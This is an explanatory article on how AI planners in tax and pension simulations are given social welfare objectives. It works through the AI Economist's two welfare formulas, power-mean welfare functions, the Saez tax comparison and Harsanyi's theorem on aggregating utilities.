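# Defining social welfare as the objective of AI-designed economic policy: one measure or several

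## What it means to give an AI planner a welfare objective

Governments set income taxes, subsidies and pension rules partly to change how much people work, what they can afford and how far apart rich and poor end up. To work out which rules are best, an economist needs a model of how people respond to them and a definition of "best". Since the early 2020s, several research groups have used AI systems to search for good rules. These systems try out policies on a simulated population and keep the ones that score well on a formula that someone has to write beforehand.

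The objective given to a planner affects which policies it chooses. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a planner built on a language model tested candidate policies in a simulated economy before choosing among them. With aggregate welfare as its objective, it chose higher and more progressive income taxes. Welfare in the final year rose by 34.40%, while hours worked fell by 12.39% and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces) fell by 11.11%. With the size of the pension fund as its objective, the planner raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%; the fund's balance grew by 87.11% and GDP fell by 2.47%. These results are hard to compare because the planner controlled taxes in one case and pensions in the other, and because welfare has no natural unit. Even so, a planner with GDP as its objective would have had strong reason to reject the tax policy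 that the welfare planner chose.

People disagree about whether a welfare objective should be one measure or several, partly because "one" and "several" can refer to different features of the same objective. Telling these features apart requires some terminology.

### The planner and the people

The usual simulation has two levels. The lower level consists of simulated people, or agents. Each agent has a skill that determines how much it earns per hour, and chooses how much to work to do as well as possible for itself. The upper level is the planner, a human or AI that sets policy to maximize a stated social objective. The planner can only set the rules, which in most of these studies are marginal tax rates, and cannot order anyone to work.

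A marginal tax rate is the share of the next unit of income that goes to tax. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 100 coins a person earns and 30% on everything above that. Someone who earns 150 coins pays 10 on the first 100 and 15 on the remaining 50, for a total of 25. But only the 30% rate matters when they decide whether to work another hour. If the planner raises that rate to 60%, they keep 40% of what the hour earns instead of 70%, and some people will stop earlier. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), the workers are language models with personas drawn from US census statistics, and the tax revenue goes back to everyone in equal shares. A worker's spending money is therefore their earnings, minus tax, plus that share.

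People adjust to the planner's policy, so the planner has to anticipate their reaction when choosing it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and followers respond. The planner also has to wait long enough to see the response. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, a planner that could change taxes every 8 steps reached 62.3% of the best achievable welfare. This rose to 90% with 128 steps between changes, and longer intervals brought no further gain.

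The common method for finding good tax rates in such a world is reinforcement learning, in which a program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Each agent's reward is its own well-being, and the planner's is social welfare. Training both at once is unstable because each side's best move keeps shifting as the other learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a remedy from the AI Economist, a 2021 tax simulation, in which the agents adapt to random taxes before the planner starts to learn. The planner of Karten and colleagues is a language model whose instructions list the best earlier tax rates with their welfare scores, and it proposes new rates to raise that score, which is still a single number.

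Researchers who build controllers usually take that number as given. Rawat observes that engineers start from an objective and ask whether they can compute the best policy for it, whereas economists put much of their effort into finding out what the objective is. Welfare economists treat this as a question with no technical answer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Manski, who counts "What constitutes social welfare?" among the questions that any comparison of policies must answer. Reinforcement learning makes the question harder to avoid. Older tax theory needed objectives simple enough to solve by hand, but *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) points out that a designer who uses reinforcement learning can choose any objective.

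### From many people to one score

Utility is a number for how well off a person is. In tax simulations it rises with the money a person has to spend and falls with the work they put in. A common form is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is spending money, L is labour, and η (eta) is a positive number that sets how fast extra money loses its value. Take η = 0.5. Going from 1 coin to 4 adds 2 units of utility, and so does going from 4 to 9, or from 9 to 16. The same gain costs three coins, then five, then seven. A coin therefore does more for a poor person than for a rich one before anyone has brought up fairness. Karten and colleagues defend the use of utility over income on the ground that the best tax rate depends on how readily people change their hours and on what extra spending is worth to them, and an income figure contains neither.

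A social welfare function is a rule that ranks policies by combining the situations of all individuals into one score. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938, and Paul Samuelson developed the idea. Their framework does not specify a formula, and *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes that choosing one requires a value judgment.

A society of two people is enough to show why. The planner can choose among three policies, and the entries under each person are that person's utilities.

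| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 36 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 32 | 15.5 | 12 |
| C | 14 | 14 | 28 | 14 | 14 |

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Policies A, B and C apply to the same two people in the same economy, and no switch between them is a Pareto improvement. Moving from A to B gives Person 1 eight units and takes sixteen from Person 2; moving from B to C gives Person 1 two more and takes another six from Person 2. Any ranking of the three policies therefore has to weigh one person's gain against the other's loss. Policy A has the highest sum, B the highest geometric mean (for two people, the square root of the product), and C the highest minimum.

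These rules belong to one family, the power mean:

W = ((1/n) Σ u_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of people, u_i is the utility of person i, Σ means "add up over everyone", and p is a parameter that the designer picks. At p = 1 the formula gives utilitarian welfare, the plain average, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, or Nash welfare. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, describe Nash welfare as highest when utilities are both high and equal. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts. Economists call this egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare, after the philosopher John Rawls. Values of p above 1 favour the people who are already doing best, so designers rarely want them.

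Lowering p gives more weight to people who have less. Under policy A with p = 1, a small gain counts the same whoever gets it. At p = 0, the same gain counts nine times as much for the person at 4 as for the person at 36, and at p = −1 it counts eighty-one times as much. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* describes a closely related family, the "prioritarian" functions, which apply a curve that flattens as it rises to each person's number and then add up the results. A power mean with p below 1 ranks policies the same way as one of these sums.

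The winning policy changes abruptly as p changes. In the example, A wins at p = 0.5 and B wins at p = 0.4, which triples the utility of the worse-off person from 4 to 12. B keeps winning until p falls to about −3.5, where C takes over. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn that a small change in p sometimes produces a dramatically different policy in realistic problems too. They add that much of the existing work simply assumes a value of p.

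Kim and colleagues define the power mean only for strictly positive utilities, because a single person at zero would make the geometric mean zero regardless of everyone else's utility. Utilities must also be comparable between people, in ways that differ by rule. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) identifies Nash welfare as the member of the family that does not depend on the scale of each person's utility, and the utilitarian sum as the one that does not depend on where each person's zero lies. In the table, multiplying Person 1's utilities by ten, as if using a finer unit for that person alone, leaves B with the highest geometric mean, but C now has the highest sum and A the highest minimum. Adding 100 to each of Person 2's original utilities instead leaves A with the highest sum, but C now has the highest geometric mean. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1935 that no empirical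 test could settle such comparisons between minds. A planner that maximizes one of these functions therefore has some assumption about how to compare people built into its inputs, whether or not its designer considered the question.

When outcomes depend on chance, the designer must also choose whether to apply the welfare measure before or after averaging over outcomes. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two people gets a utility of 36 and which gets 4. If the planner takes the minimum in each outcome and then averages, the result is 4. If it averages each person's utility first and then takes the minimum, the result is 20. Kim and colleagues say that taking the minimum first suits cases where a single run matters most, while averaging first suits policies that run many times, so that gains accumulate.

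Every rule so far depends only on individuals' utilities. This reflects welfarism, the view that policies should be judged only by how well off they leave individuals. On this view, two policies that produce the same list of utilities are equally good, even if one of them breaks a promise or taxes two identical people differently.

Some planners also use a measure of the distribution itself. The best known is the Gini index, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, towards 1, where one person has everything. It is the sum of the absolute differences in income over all ordered pairs of people, divided by twice the number of people times total income. If the figures in the table were incomes, the index would be 0.4 for policy A, 0.125 for B and 0 for C. With only two people, it cannot exceed 0.5. The index makes a poor objective on its own because it is 0 whether both people have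 14 or both have 1. Designers therefore combine it with a measure of the economy's size. One version of the AI Economist, for instance, multiplies a Gini-based equality score by total income.

### Three choices behind "one or several"

A designer deciding whether welfare should be one measure or several must make three choices, and making one does not settle the others.

One choice is what to measure for each person, which could be income alone, income and leisure, or a longer list that includes health and security. In The Regulatory Review, Adler treats converting a person's "bundle" of attributes into a single well-being number as a separate problem from choosing the rule for ranking whole populations. In the framework of Adler's *Measuring Social Welfare*, a measure of well-being turns each outcome into a list of numbers, one per person, and a separate rule then ranks the lists.

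That ranking rule, which includes p, is another choice. It also matters whether the objective first combines measures within each person or aggregates each measure across the population. Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 2. In one society their health scores are also 10 and 2, and in another they are 2 and 10. Average income and average health are both 6 in each society, so an objective built on national averages cannot distinguish them. Adding each person's income and health first gives totals of 20 and 4 in the first society, and 12 and 12 in the second. Adler's order, persons first and population afterwards, therefore keeps the information about who is badly off on every measure.

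The remaining choice is whether to merge the dimensions before or after the optimizer runs. If the designer merges them before, they fix an exchange rate, meaning how much of one dimension to give up for a unit of another, and the planner returns a single policy. If they merge them after, the optimizer produces a range of policies, ideally the Pareto set, in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, and somebody picks one. Rawat describes a climate-policy system, JUSTICE, that takes the second approach to lowering global temperature and raising economic output. Its builders trained one policy for each of a hundred different weightings and kept those that no other policy beat on both objectives. Each training run still combined the two objectives into a weighted sum, but nobody had to commit to a weighting before seeing the results.

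A scalar objective returns one number, but it can combine as many inputs as the designer likes. It is often confused with a single metric, which is one observed statistic used as the whole objective, such as total income or the pension-fund balance in *Economic World Model*. With Karten and colleagues' hundred workers, the planner's score combines each worker's spending money and labour, so it is a scalar with two hundred inputs. Conversely, a designer could measure only income and still keep average income and the lowest income as two separate objectives. An argument against GDP as a target therefore doesn't by itself count against scalar objectives, though people often use it that way.

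There are four main positions on what an AI planner's objective should be. A designer can hold more than one of them because they concern different choices. The first is that the designer should write a single social welfare function that includes everything that matters, and have the planner maximize it. The second is that welfare has several dimensions, and the objective must represent each one explicitly, even if it eventually combines them. The third is that the objectives should stay separate while the optimizer runs, and people who can see the available policies should decide the trade-off. The fourth is that the people who will live under the policy should choose the objective. Karten and colleagues try something close to this in a variant where workers vote at the end of each tax year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger.

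## Welfare formulas in AI tax simulations and what they reward

A team from Salesforce Research and Harvard University built the AI Economist, a tax simulation that required an explicit welfare objective. They wrote two objectives, trained planners on each, and published the resulting taxes. They released the work as a preprint in 2020, revised it in 2021 and published it in *Science Advances* in 2022. The versions share the same main ideas but differ in some results and in how they describe one of the objectives.

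### A small economy with ten tax years

Zheng and colleagues built a simulated world called Gather-Trade-Build, with four agents in some experiments and ten in others. The agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house requires one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins depending on the builder's fixed skill. Every action takes effort. In the settings Zheng and colleagues listed in 2021, moving one square takes 0.21 units of labour and building a house takes 2.1. Without being assigned jobs, agents with low building skill learn to gather and sell, while the most skilled learn to buy materials and build.

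A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner picks a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Each rate is a multiple of five percentage points from 0% to 100%, so there are about 1.8 billion possible schedules. The bracket limits copy the US federal income tax, with 1,000 dollars scaled to one coin, so the top bracket starts at about 510 coins. At the end of the year everyone pays their tax and the revenue goes back to them in equal shares, so anyone who paid less than the average gets back more than they paid. The planner can see what each agent owns and what things cost, but it has to tax income because it cannot see skill.

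The planner's reward at each step is the change in social welfare since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes would add up to social welfare at the end of the tenth year, but the 2021 settings include a discount factor of 0.998 per step. Over 1,000 steps, this makes a gain in the last step count for about 14% as much as the same gain at the start. Discounting therefore favors early gains whichever welfare formula the planner uses. The discount factor appears in a table of training settings, but it is also a judgment about how much later years matter.

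### The two formulas

One objective multiplies equality by productivity:

equality = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

welfare = equality × total coins

N is the number of agents, and the Gini index is calculated from the coins they hold after tax and redistribution. The ordinary Gini index for N agents cannot exceed (N − 1)/N, so the correction factor rescales it to make equality 0 when one agent has all the coins and 1 when every agent has the same number.

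The other objective is a weighted average of utilities:

welfare = Σ ω_i u_i, with ω_i proportional to 1/C_i

C_i is the number of coins person i has, the weights ω_i add up to 1, and u_i is the utility formula from the previous section, with η set to 0.23.

Zheng and colleagues call this weighted average "utilitarian" in 2021 and 2022. The label is a bit misleading, because their 2020 preprint used it only for equal weights and listed inverse-income weighting as a separate option, next to a Rawlsian one that counts only the poorest. Under equal weights and η = 0.23, a coin for someone who has 10 coins adds 1.7 times as much welfare as a coin for someone who has 100. Inverse-income weights, held fixed, raise that ratio tenfold, to about 17.

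The product formula measures only each person's coins, while the weighted-utility formula also includes their labour. A planner that maximizes weighted utility therefore has to account for how much people work to earn their coins.

Zheng and colleagues make a fairly brief case for the product formula's two ingredients. They cite evidence that large inequality gaps reduce economic opportunity and harm health, and they describe the product as a balance between equality and productivity. Multiplying the two sets a specific exchange rate between people, but that rate is not obvious from the formula.

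### What equality times productivity rewards

The exchange rate follows from the definitions above alone, in a few lines of algebra that are not in the papers.

Rank the N people from poorest (i = 1) to richest (i = N), and let x_i be the coins of person i. The Gini index adds up the gaps between all pairs of people. In that sum, person i's coins appear with a plus sign once for each of the i − 1 people below them, and with a minus sign once for each of the N − i people above. The net count is 2i − N − 1. Counting every pair in both orders doubles it, and the 2 in the Gini index's denominator cancels the doubling. This gives

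Gini × total coins = (1/N) Σ (2i − N − 1) x_i

Substituting this into the objective, and collecting the terms for each person, leaves

equality × total coins = Σ [2(N − i) / (N − 1)] x_i

The product of equality and productivity is therefore a weighted sum of everyone's coins, with weights that depend only on rank. With four people the weights, from poorest to richest, are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. The richest person's weight is zero for any number of people. With two people the score is twice what the poorer one has, which makes it a Rawlsian objective in coins. If the utilities of policies A, B and C in the previous section were coins, the scores would be 8, 24 and 28, and the planner would choose C, the policy with the highest minimum.

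The table applies the formula to four small societies. Its last column shows an older measure from the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1976 proposed judging national income by multiplying mean income by one minus the Gini index.

| Coins of the four people | Total | Equality | Equality × productivity | Sen's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 100 | 160 | 0.42 | 66.7 | 22.5 |
| 10, 20, 30, 200 | 260 | 0.26 | 66.7 | 28.8 |
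| 10, 20, 30, 30 | 90 | 0.74 | 66.7 | 18.1 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 80.0 | 20.0 |

In the second row, the richest person has doubled their coins and nobody else has lost any. This is a Pareto improvement if nobody worked harder for it, but the score does not change. In the third row, the richest person has lost 70 of their 100 coins, which is 44% of the economy, and again the score does not change. The society in the fourth row has half as many coins as the first but a higher score.

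Sen's measure has almost the same formula but gives the richest person some weight. The same algebra gives person i a weight of (2(N − i) + 1)/N², so with four people the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. With these weights, Sen's measure ranks the second society above the first and the first above the fourth. The change comes from the correction factor N/(N − 1), which is used to make equality run from 0 to 1. The factor makes a visible difference with four agents, but it matters less as the population grows, because the richest person's weight in Sen's measure shrinks compared with everyone else's.

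A planner with the product formula has good reason to keep the richest person working and trading, but only because of what reaches everybody else. The richest person pays taxes, and the other agents receive most of that money. If the richest of four pays one more coin in tax, each person gets a quarter of a coin back. The four weights add up to 4, so the score rises by exactly 1. The richest person also buys wood and stone from the others.

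The formula also leaves out labour. Take four people with 100 coins each, and suppose a new tax schedule leads each to earn 10 more. With η = 0.23, the extra coins add about 3.4 units of utility per person. If the extra work lowers each person's utility by 5 units, all four are worse off even though the score rises from 400 to 440. Agents choose their own hours and won't take on work that isn't worth it to them under the current taxes, but this is only a partial safeguard, because taxes and refunds change what is worth doing and the planner compares schedules on coins alone.

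A designer who thinks policy should serve people in proportion to how far down the ranking they are might reasonably accept the formula and be happy to ignore one person at the top. But this is quite a strong position, and "a balance between equality and productivity" does not obviously convey it.

### When a gain lowers the weighted-utility score

The weighted-utility formula avoids the labour problem and gives everyone a positive weight. But its weights depend on the outcomes the planner is trying to improve, which creates a different weakness. The calculations here again do not appear in the papers.

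In a two-person example, one person has 10 coins, the other has a varying amount, and labour is zero for both. The example assumes that the simulation recomputes the weights from current coins.

| Coins | Weight on the second person | Second person's utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 50% | 6.3 | 6.35 |
| 10, 100 | 9.1% | 43.7 | 9.75 |
| 10, 200 | 4.8% | 75.5 | 9.64 |
| 10, 1,000 | 1.0% | 263.9 | 8.90 |

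When the second person goes from 100 coins to 200, the score falls from 9.75 to 9.64, even though nobody loses anything. The planner would therefore count a Pareto improvement as a loss. The second person's utility rises by almost 32 units, but their weight nearly halves. Because the weights must add up to 1, the lost weight goes to the poorer person, whose utility is only 6.35, and this lowers the average. The score peaks when the second person has about 109 coins, then falls towards 6.35 as their wealth grows without limit, which is the score if both people had 10 coins.

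Fixed weights would prevent this. If the planner kept the weights from when the second person had 100 coins, the score would rise to about 12.6 when that person had 200.

It is unclear how often the problem arose in training, partly because the papers describe the weights in different ways. In the 2021 and 2022 versions, the equation ties them to C_i, the agent's current coins, but the accompanying text refers to pre-tax income. The 2020 preprint, which used this formula to evaluate results, specifies coins after tax at the end of the run. If the weights depend on pre-tax income, a person who gains through a tax refund keeps the same weight, and the score counts the gain properly. A person who gains by earning more would still get a lower weight. The released code would show which definition was used to train the planner.

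### The Saez tax and the size of the gains

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with three alternatives: no taxes at all, a version of the 2018 US federal tax schedule, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The Saez tax is the most demanding of these comparisons, because it comes from a theory of what the best tax rates are. It sets the marginal rate at income z to

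τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) e(z))

G(z) is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than z, on a scale where the average for the whole population is 1. If society places a low value on extra money for them, G is small and the best rate is high. a(z) describes the shape of the income distribution. In the top bracket it equals m/(m − z), where m is the average income in the bracket and z is its lower limit, so if top earners make twice the limit on average, a is 2. e(z) is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's earnings rise when they keep 1% more of each extra coin. If people respond strongly to taxes, e is large and the best rate is lower.

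The product objective gives the richest person a weight of zero. If only that person reaches the top bracket, then G = 0 and this formula gives a top rate of 1/(1 + a·e), which is the rate that raises the most revenue. With a = 2, it would be about 36% at an elasticity of 0.87 and about 14% at an elasticity of 3.

In the simulation, Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity at about 0.87 by the usual method of regressing total income on tax rates. When they instead tried many values in the Saez formula, welfare was highest at around 3. They attribute much of the gap to trade. If the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder buys fewer materials. Prices and sales then fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although their incomes are far from that bracket. The Saez analysis misses this effect because it assumes that one person's response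 to a tax doesn't change anyone else's income.

In a simpler economy where that assumption holds, the learned planner and the Saez formula reached nearly the same tax rates and the same welfare. This economy had 100 agents who each chose their hours once and did not trade. The agreement is useful evidence that the training method works. In Gather-Trade-Build the learned planner did better:

| Gain over the Saez tax | 4 agents | 10 agents |
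|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | over 12% | over 8.6% |
| Inverse-income-weighted utility | over 8% | over 2% |

These figures come from the more open of the two maps. On the other, water splits the agents into two groups with different access to resources. The learned planner had the highest average welfare in every scenario on that map too, but in one scenario its lead over the US schedule on the product formula was not statistically significant.

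The gains in the top row are less impressive than they look. The Saez formula maximizes a weighted average of utilities, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it does not explicitly optimize the product of equality and productivity. Part of the 12% gain therefore arises because the AI planner was trained on the measure used for the comparison and the Saez formula was designed for a different one. The bottom row is a fairer comparison, and there the AI planner's advantage with ten agents is only a little over 2%. Even this comparison is inexact, because the 2020 preprint's version of the formula set its weights as though extra money were worth the same to people however much they already had.

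In another respect, the published comparison gives the Saez tax an advantage. The 2020 preprint used an elasticity from a regression and reported a 16% gain over the Saez tax on the product formula. In the later versions, Zheng and colleagues used the best elasticity they could find for each scenario and objective, and reported a 12% gain with four agents. Other details also changed, but the improved Saez tax probably explains some of the drop.

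Percentages are also hard to compare between the rows, because utility, unlike coins, has no natural zero. Adding 10 to everyone's utility would change the 8% without changing which policy scores higher.

The choice of objective shows more clearly in how the alternatives rank than in the size of the gains. When Zheng and colleagues measured weighted utility, the Saez tax beat the US federal schedule in every scenario. When they measured equality times productivity, the US schedule often came out ahead, especially with ten agents. The Saez formula used the elasticity that best suited each objective, so the taxes were not tuned to produce this reversal. Rawat's survey also concludes that the welfare ranking of these tax schedules depends on the designer's choice of social welfare function.

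The choice of objective sometimes changed the learned taxes too. With four agents, the planner arrived at similar schedules under both formulas. Its rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side, so the schedule was neither progressive nor regressive. It moved 46% more wealth from the most skilled builder to everyone else than the other tax systems did. With ten agents the schedules diverged, and overall rates were lower under equality times productivity, even though that formula gives the richest person no weight. One plausible reason is that the formula ignores labour. High taxes reduce work, and the effort people save offsets some of the loss only under a formula that counts labour.

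Zheng and colleagues say that the economies are too complex for them to explain the tax schedules intuitively. But repeated training runs with the same map and objective produced similar taxes, so the planner's results are stable. Runs with different maps or objectives produced quite different taxes.

### Agents that game the tax

The agents also learned to reduce their tax bills. High earners alternated between earning a lot in one tax year and little in the next. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and distinguish it from tax evasion, in which people hide income. The simulated agents cannot hide anything from the planner.

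A simplified schedule shows why gaming works. If the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that, someone who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 55 each time, or 110 in total. Someone who earns 50 in one year and 250 in the next pays 25 and then 65, or 90 in total, on the same 300 coins. If the two rates are swapped, the steady earner pays 70 in total and the uneven earner pays 90. Making income uneven lowers total tax only where the marginal rate falls as income rises. Consistent with this, agents in the simulation gamed the learned taxes and, in the 2020 experiments, the Saez tax, both of which have falling rates over some range of incomes. They did not game the US schedule, whose rates only rise.

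The learned planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but it still collected more than the other tax systems. The planner was rewarded for finding the highest-scoring schedule, even if that schedule allowed gaming. A legislature might want to stop the practice anyway, because two people who earn the same amount over ten years can owe different amounts of tax if only one of them games the schedule. Neither welfare formula penalizes that difference directly. It affects the score only through how many coins each person has and, under the weighted-utility formula, how much they work.

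### Trials with human players

The 2020 preprint also tested whether a tax designed for AI agents would work on people. Zheng and colleagues recruited US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a version of the game in groups of four. Each participant received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their utility in the game, and total pay came to roughly $20 an hour. Each group was meant to play four five-minute rounds, one under each tax system, in random order.

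People played a simpler game than the agents had. It had no trading, because Zheng and colleagues could not find an interface that people could use quickly enough, and only building counted as labour. People were also slower than the agents and earned less, so the researchers divided the tax bracket limits by three. For the AI tax in these trials, they picked one fixed schedule from several candidates. This schedule, which they called "Camelback", had a hump of high rates on middle incomes.

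The Camelback schedule did significantly better than no tax on equality times productivity, which the AI planner was trained to maximize, but only about as well as the Saez and US schedules. It did significantly better than all three on inverse-income-weighted utility, which the planner was not trained to maximize. These results give some reason to hope that a policy that is good by one reasonable standard will be good by others, but they are weak evidence that optimizing a particular measure in simulation will raise that measure among people.

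Some features of the trials call for caution. Zheng and colleagues dropped the 14 of 125 rounds in which the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total, reasoning that these usually involved connection problems or players who did not take part. This is sensible, but total coins are one of the two factors in the product formula, so the filter selects partly on the outcome. People also behaved in ways the AI agents did not, such as blocking each other from reaching resources and sometimes trapping other players in corners. Since the bonus paid each player for their own utility, the trials could show how people respond to a tax, but not whether they agreed with the objective behind it.

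### What later simulators optimize

Later work has kept the basic setup while changing the size of the economy, the type of planner and sometimes the objective. *EconoJax* (Ponse, Plaat and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the AI Economist's world without the map, so agents gather, build and trade but never move. Training with 100 agents takes about 13 minutes, compared with days for the original. The results are broadly the same, with taxes raising equality a good deal and reducing productivity a little.

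EconoJax also keeps the product of equality and productivity as the government's default goal. Ponse and colleagues justify this by pointing to a United Nations report that treats both as important aims of taxation, and they let users substitute another goal. They add a setting, ω, that controls how much equality matters. Their printed definition of equality appears to contain a sign error. The version that makes sense of the setting is

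equality = ω (1 − Gini) + 1 − ω

With ω = 0 the planner maximizes total coins, and with ω = 1, the default, it maximizes total coins times one minus the Gini index. If this is the ordinary Gini index, the default is Sen's measure multiplied by the number of people. By the earlier algebra, the poorest of 100 people then has a weight of 1.99 and the richest has a weight of 0.01. At ω = 0.5 the weights range from about 1.5 for the poorest to about 0.5 for the richest.

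This makes the designer's choice clearer, because one visible number now controls how steeply the weights fall. But the default is described as weighing productivity and equality equally, and few people would guess that this means counting the poorest person 199 times as much as the richest. The government's score also still omits labour, although each agent's own utility includes it.

Ponse and colleagues also set η to 0.27 and say that this mirrors the AI Economist, but the AI Economist's 2021 settings list 0.23. At 0.27, a coin is worth 1.9 times as much to someone with 10 coins as to someone with 100, compared with 1.7 times at 0.23. The difference is small, but no one argues for either value, even though η expresses how much more money matters to the poor than to the rich.

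Unlike the government in EconoJax, Karten and colleagues' planner counts labour. The welfare-maximizing taxes in *Economic World Model* reduced both working hours and GDP. The product formula would count the lost output but not the added free time. If GDP stands in for total coins, equality would have to rise by 12.5% to restore the product to its original value. The same reform could therefore be a large success under one objective and a failure under the other, depending on how it changed the income distribution.

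All of these results also depend on what the simulated people can do. Rawat notes that the rankings depend on the assumption that people respond only in ways the simulation includes. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build cannot hide income or leave the country. If they could, the planner would lose more revenue from high rates, and the best tax schedule under either formula might be quite different.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation lacks grounding in real-world data, has few agents, and uses relatively simple utilities for both the agents and the planner. They also warn that someone could manipulate a larger version to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI system. They call their results a first step that is not ready for real-world policy, and in 2020 they declined to endorse the tax schedule their planner had produced. They report no case of a government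 setting taxes with the system, and their evidence on human behaviour comes entirely from the online game.

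## The case for a single welfare function

The AI Economist's product formula ignored labour and gave the richest person no weight, and its weighted-utility formula could count a Pareto improvement as a loss. Someone who favours a single welfare function can acknowledge these faults and conclude that the designers should have written a better function. Every planner has to trade one person's gain against another's loss, and income against health or leisure. The argument for a single function starts from the claim that these trade-offs should at least be consistent with each other.

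### Consistent choices and the function behind them

Harsanyi (1955) recounts in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that economists before Bergson treated social welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities. Followers of the economist Vilfredo Pareto discredited that idea, so Bergson left the form of his social welfare function open. Samuelson required only that the ranking behind the function be complete, meaning that it ranks any two policies or declares them tied, and transitive, meaning that if policy A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

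A planner that breaks the second condition can harm itself. For example, a planner might choose between two policies by picking the one that scores better on more dimensions, without weighing those dimensions against each other.

| Policy | Income | Health | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X beats Y on income and leisure, Y beats Z on income and health, and Z beats X on health and leisure. Suppose each change of policy lowers income by 0.1 points. Starting from X, the planner switches to Z, then to Y, then back to X, and approves of every step. It ends up with its original policy and 0.3 points less income. Philosophers call this a money pump.

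A planner that foresaw all three offers could refuse the first. But it would then be choosing on some basis other than its rule, and there would still be no best policy under the rule, because each of the three ranks below another.

If a ranking is complete and transitive, it is usually easy to find a function that represents it. With a finite list of policies, the designer can score the worst 1, the next worst 2, and so on. With a continuous range of policies, the ranking must also have no sudden jumps. For example, a planner might put security first and use income only to break ties. If security and income both vary continuously, the planner's choices are consistent, but no function can represent its ranking by giving each policy a single score.

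This result applies equally to a cabinet that argues over a page of indicators until it reaches a decision. If the cabinet's decisions are consistent, some function describes them, but it may be impossible to write that function down in advance, and an AI planner needs one written in advance. The result also gives no reason to prefer one function to another.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi greatly narrowed the choice by considering policies with uncertain effects. A lottery here is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Harsanyi assumed that rankings of lotteries satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of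 A and C is exactly as good as B.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with a temperature scale.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem in terms of what is good for people, where Harsanyi himself wrote about their preferences. It assumes that the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms, and that the overall ranking does too. It also assumes that the overall ranking respects unanimity. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall. Harsanyi concluded that the overall ranking must take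 the form

W = Σ a_i U_i

where U_i is the expected utility of person i and a_i is a positive weight.

The proof represents each lottery as a list of the expected utilities it gives the people affected. Two lotteries with the same list are equally good for everyone, so they must be equally good overall, and W can depend only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between the two original values. The same is true of W, because the overall ranking also obeys the expected-utility axioms. W must therefore turn the average of two lists into the average of their scores, and only a weighted sum, up to an added constant, has this property.

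In an example with two people, a planner values the outcome (0, 0) at 0, (1, 0) at 3 and (0, 1) at 2, where each pair lists the two people's utilities. A fair coin toss between the last two outcomes is worth 2.5 to the planner and gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. A policy that gives each person 0.5 for certain is as good for both of them as the coin toss, so it must also be worth 2.5. The planner can't value the certain policy more highly for leaving the two people equal.

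A planner that adds such a bonus will sometimes reject an option that everyone prefers. In an earlier example, a coin toss gave one of two people a utility of 36 and the other 4, so each could expect 20. A planner that scores outcomes by their geometric mean values this toss at 12, since √(36 × 4) = 12 whichever way the coin lands. It would therefore choose to give both people 13 for certain, though both would prefer the toss. A planner that scores outcomes by their minimum would even choose to give them 5 each. This is probably the part of Harsanyi's argument that should worry a designer most, since many popular welfare functions, including every power mean with p below 1, can lead to such choices when the planner applies them to each outcome and then averages the results.

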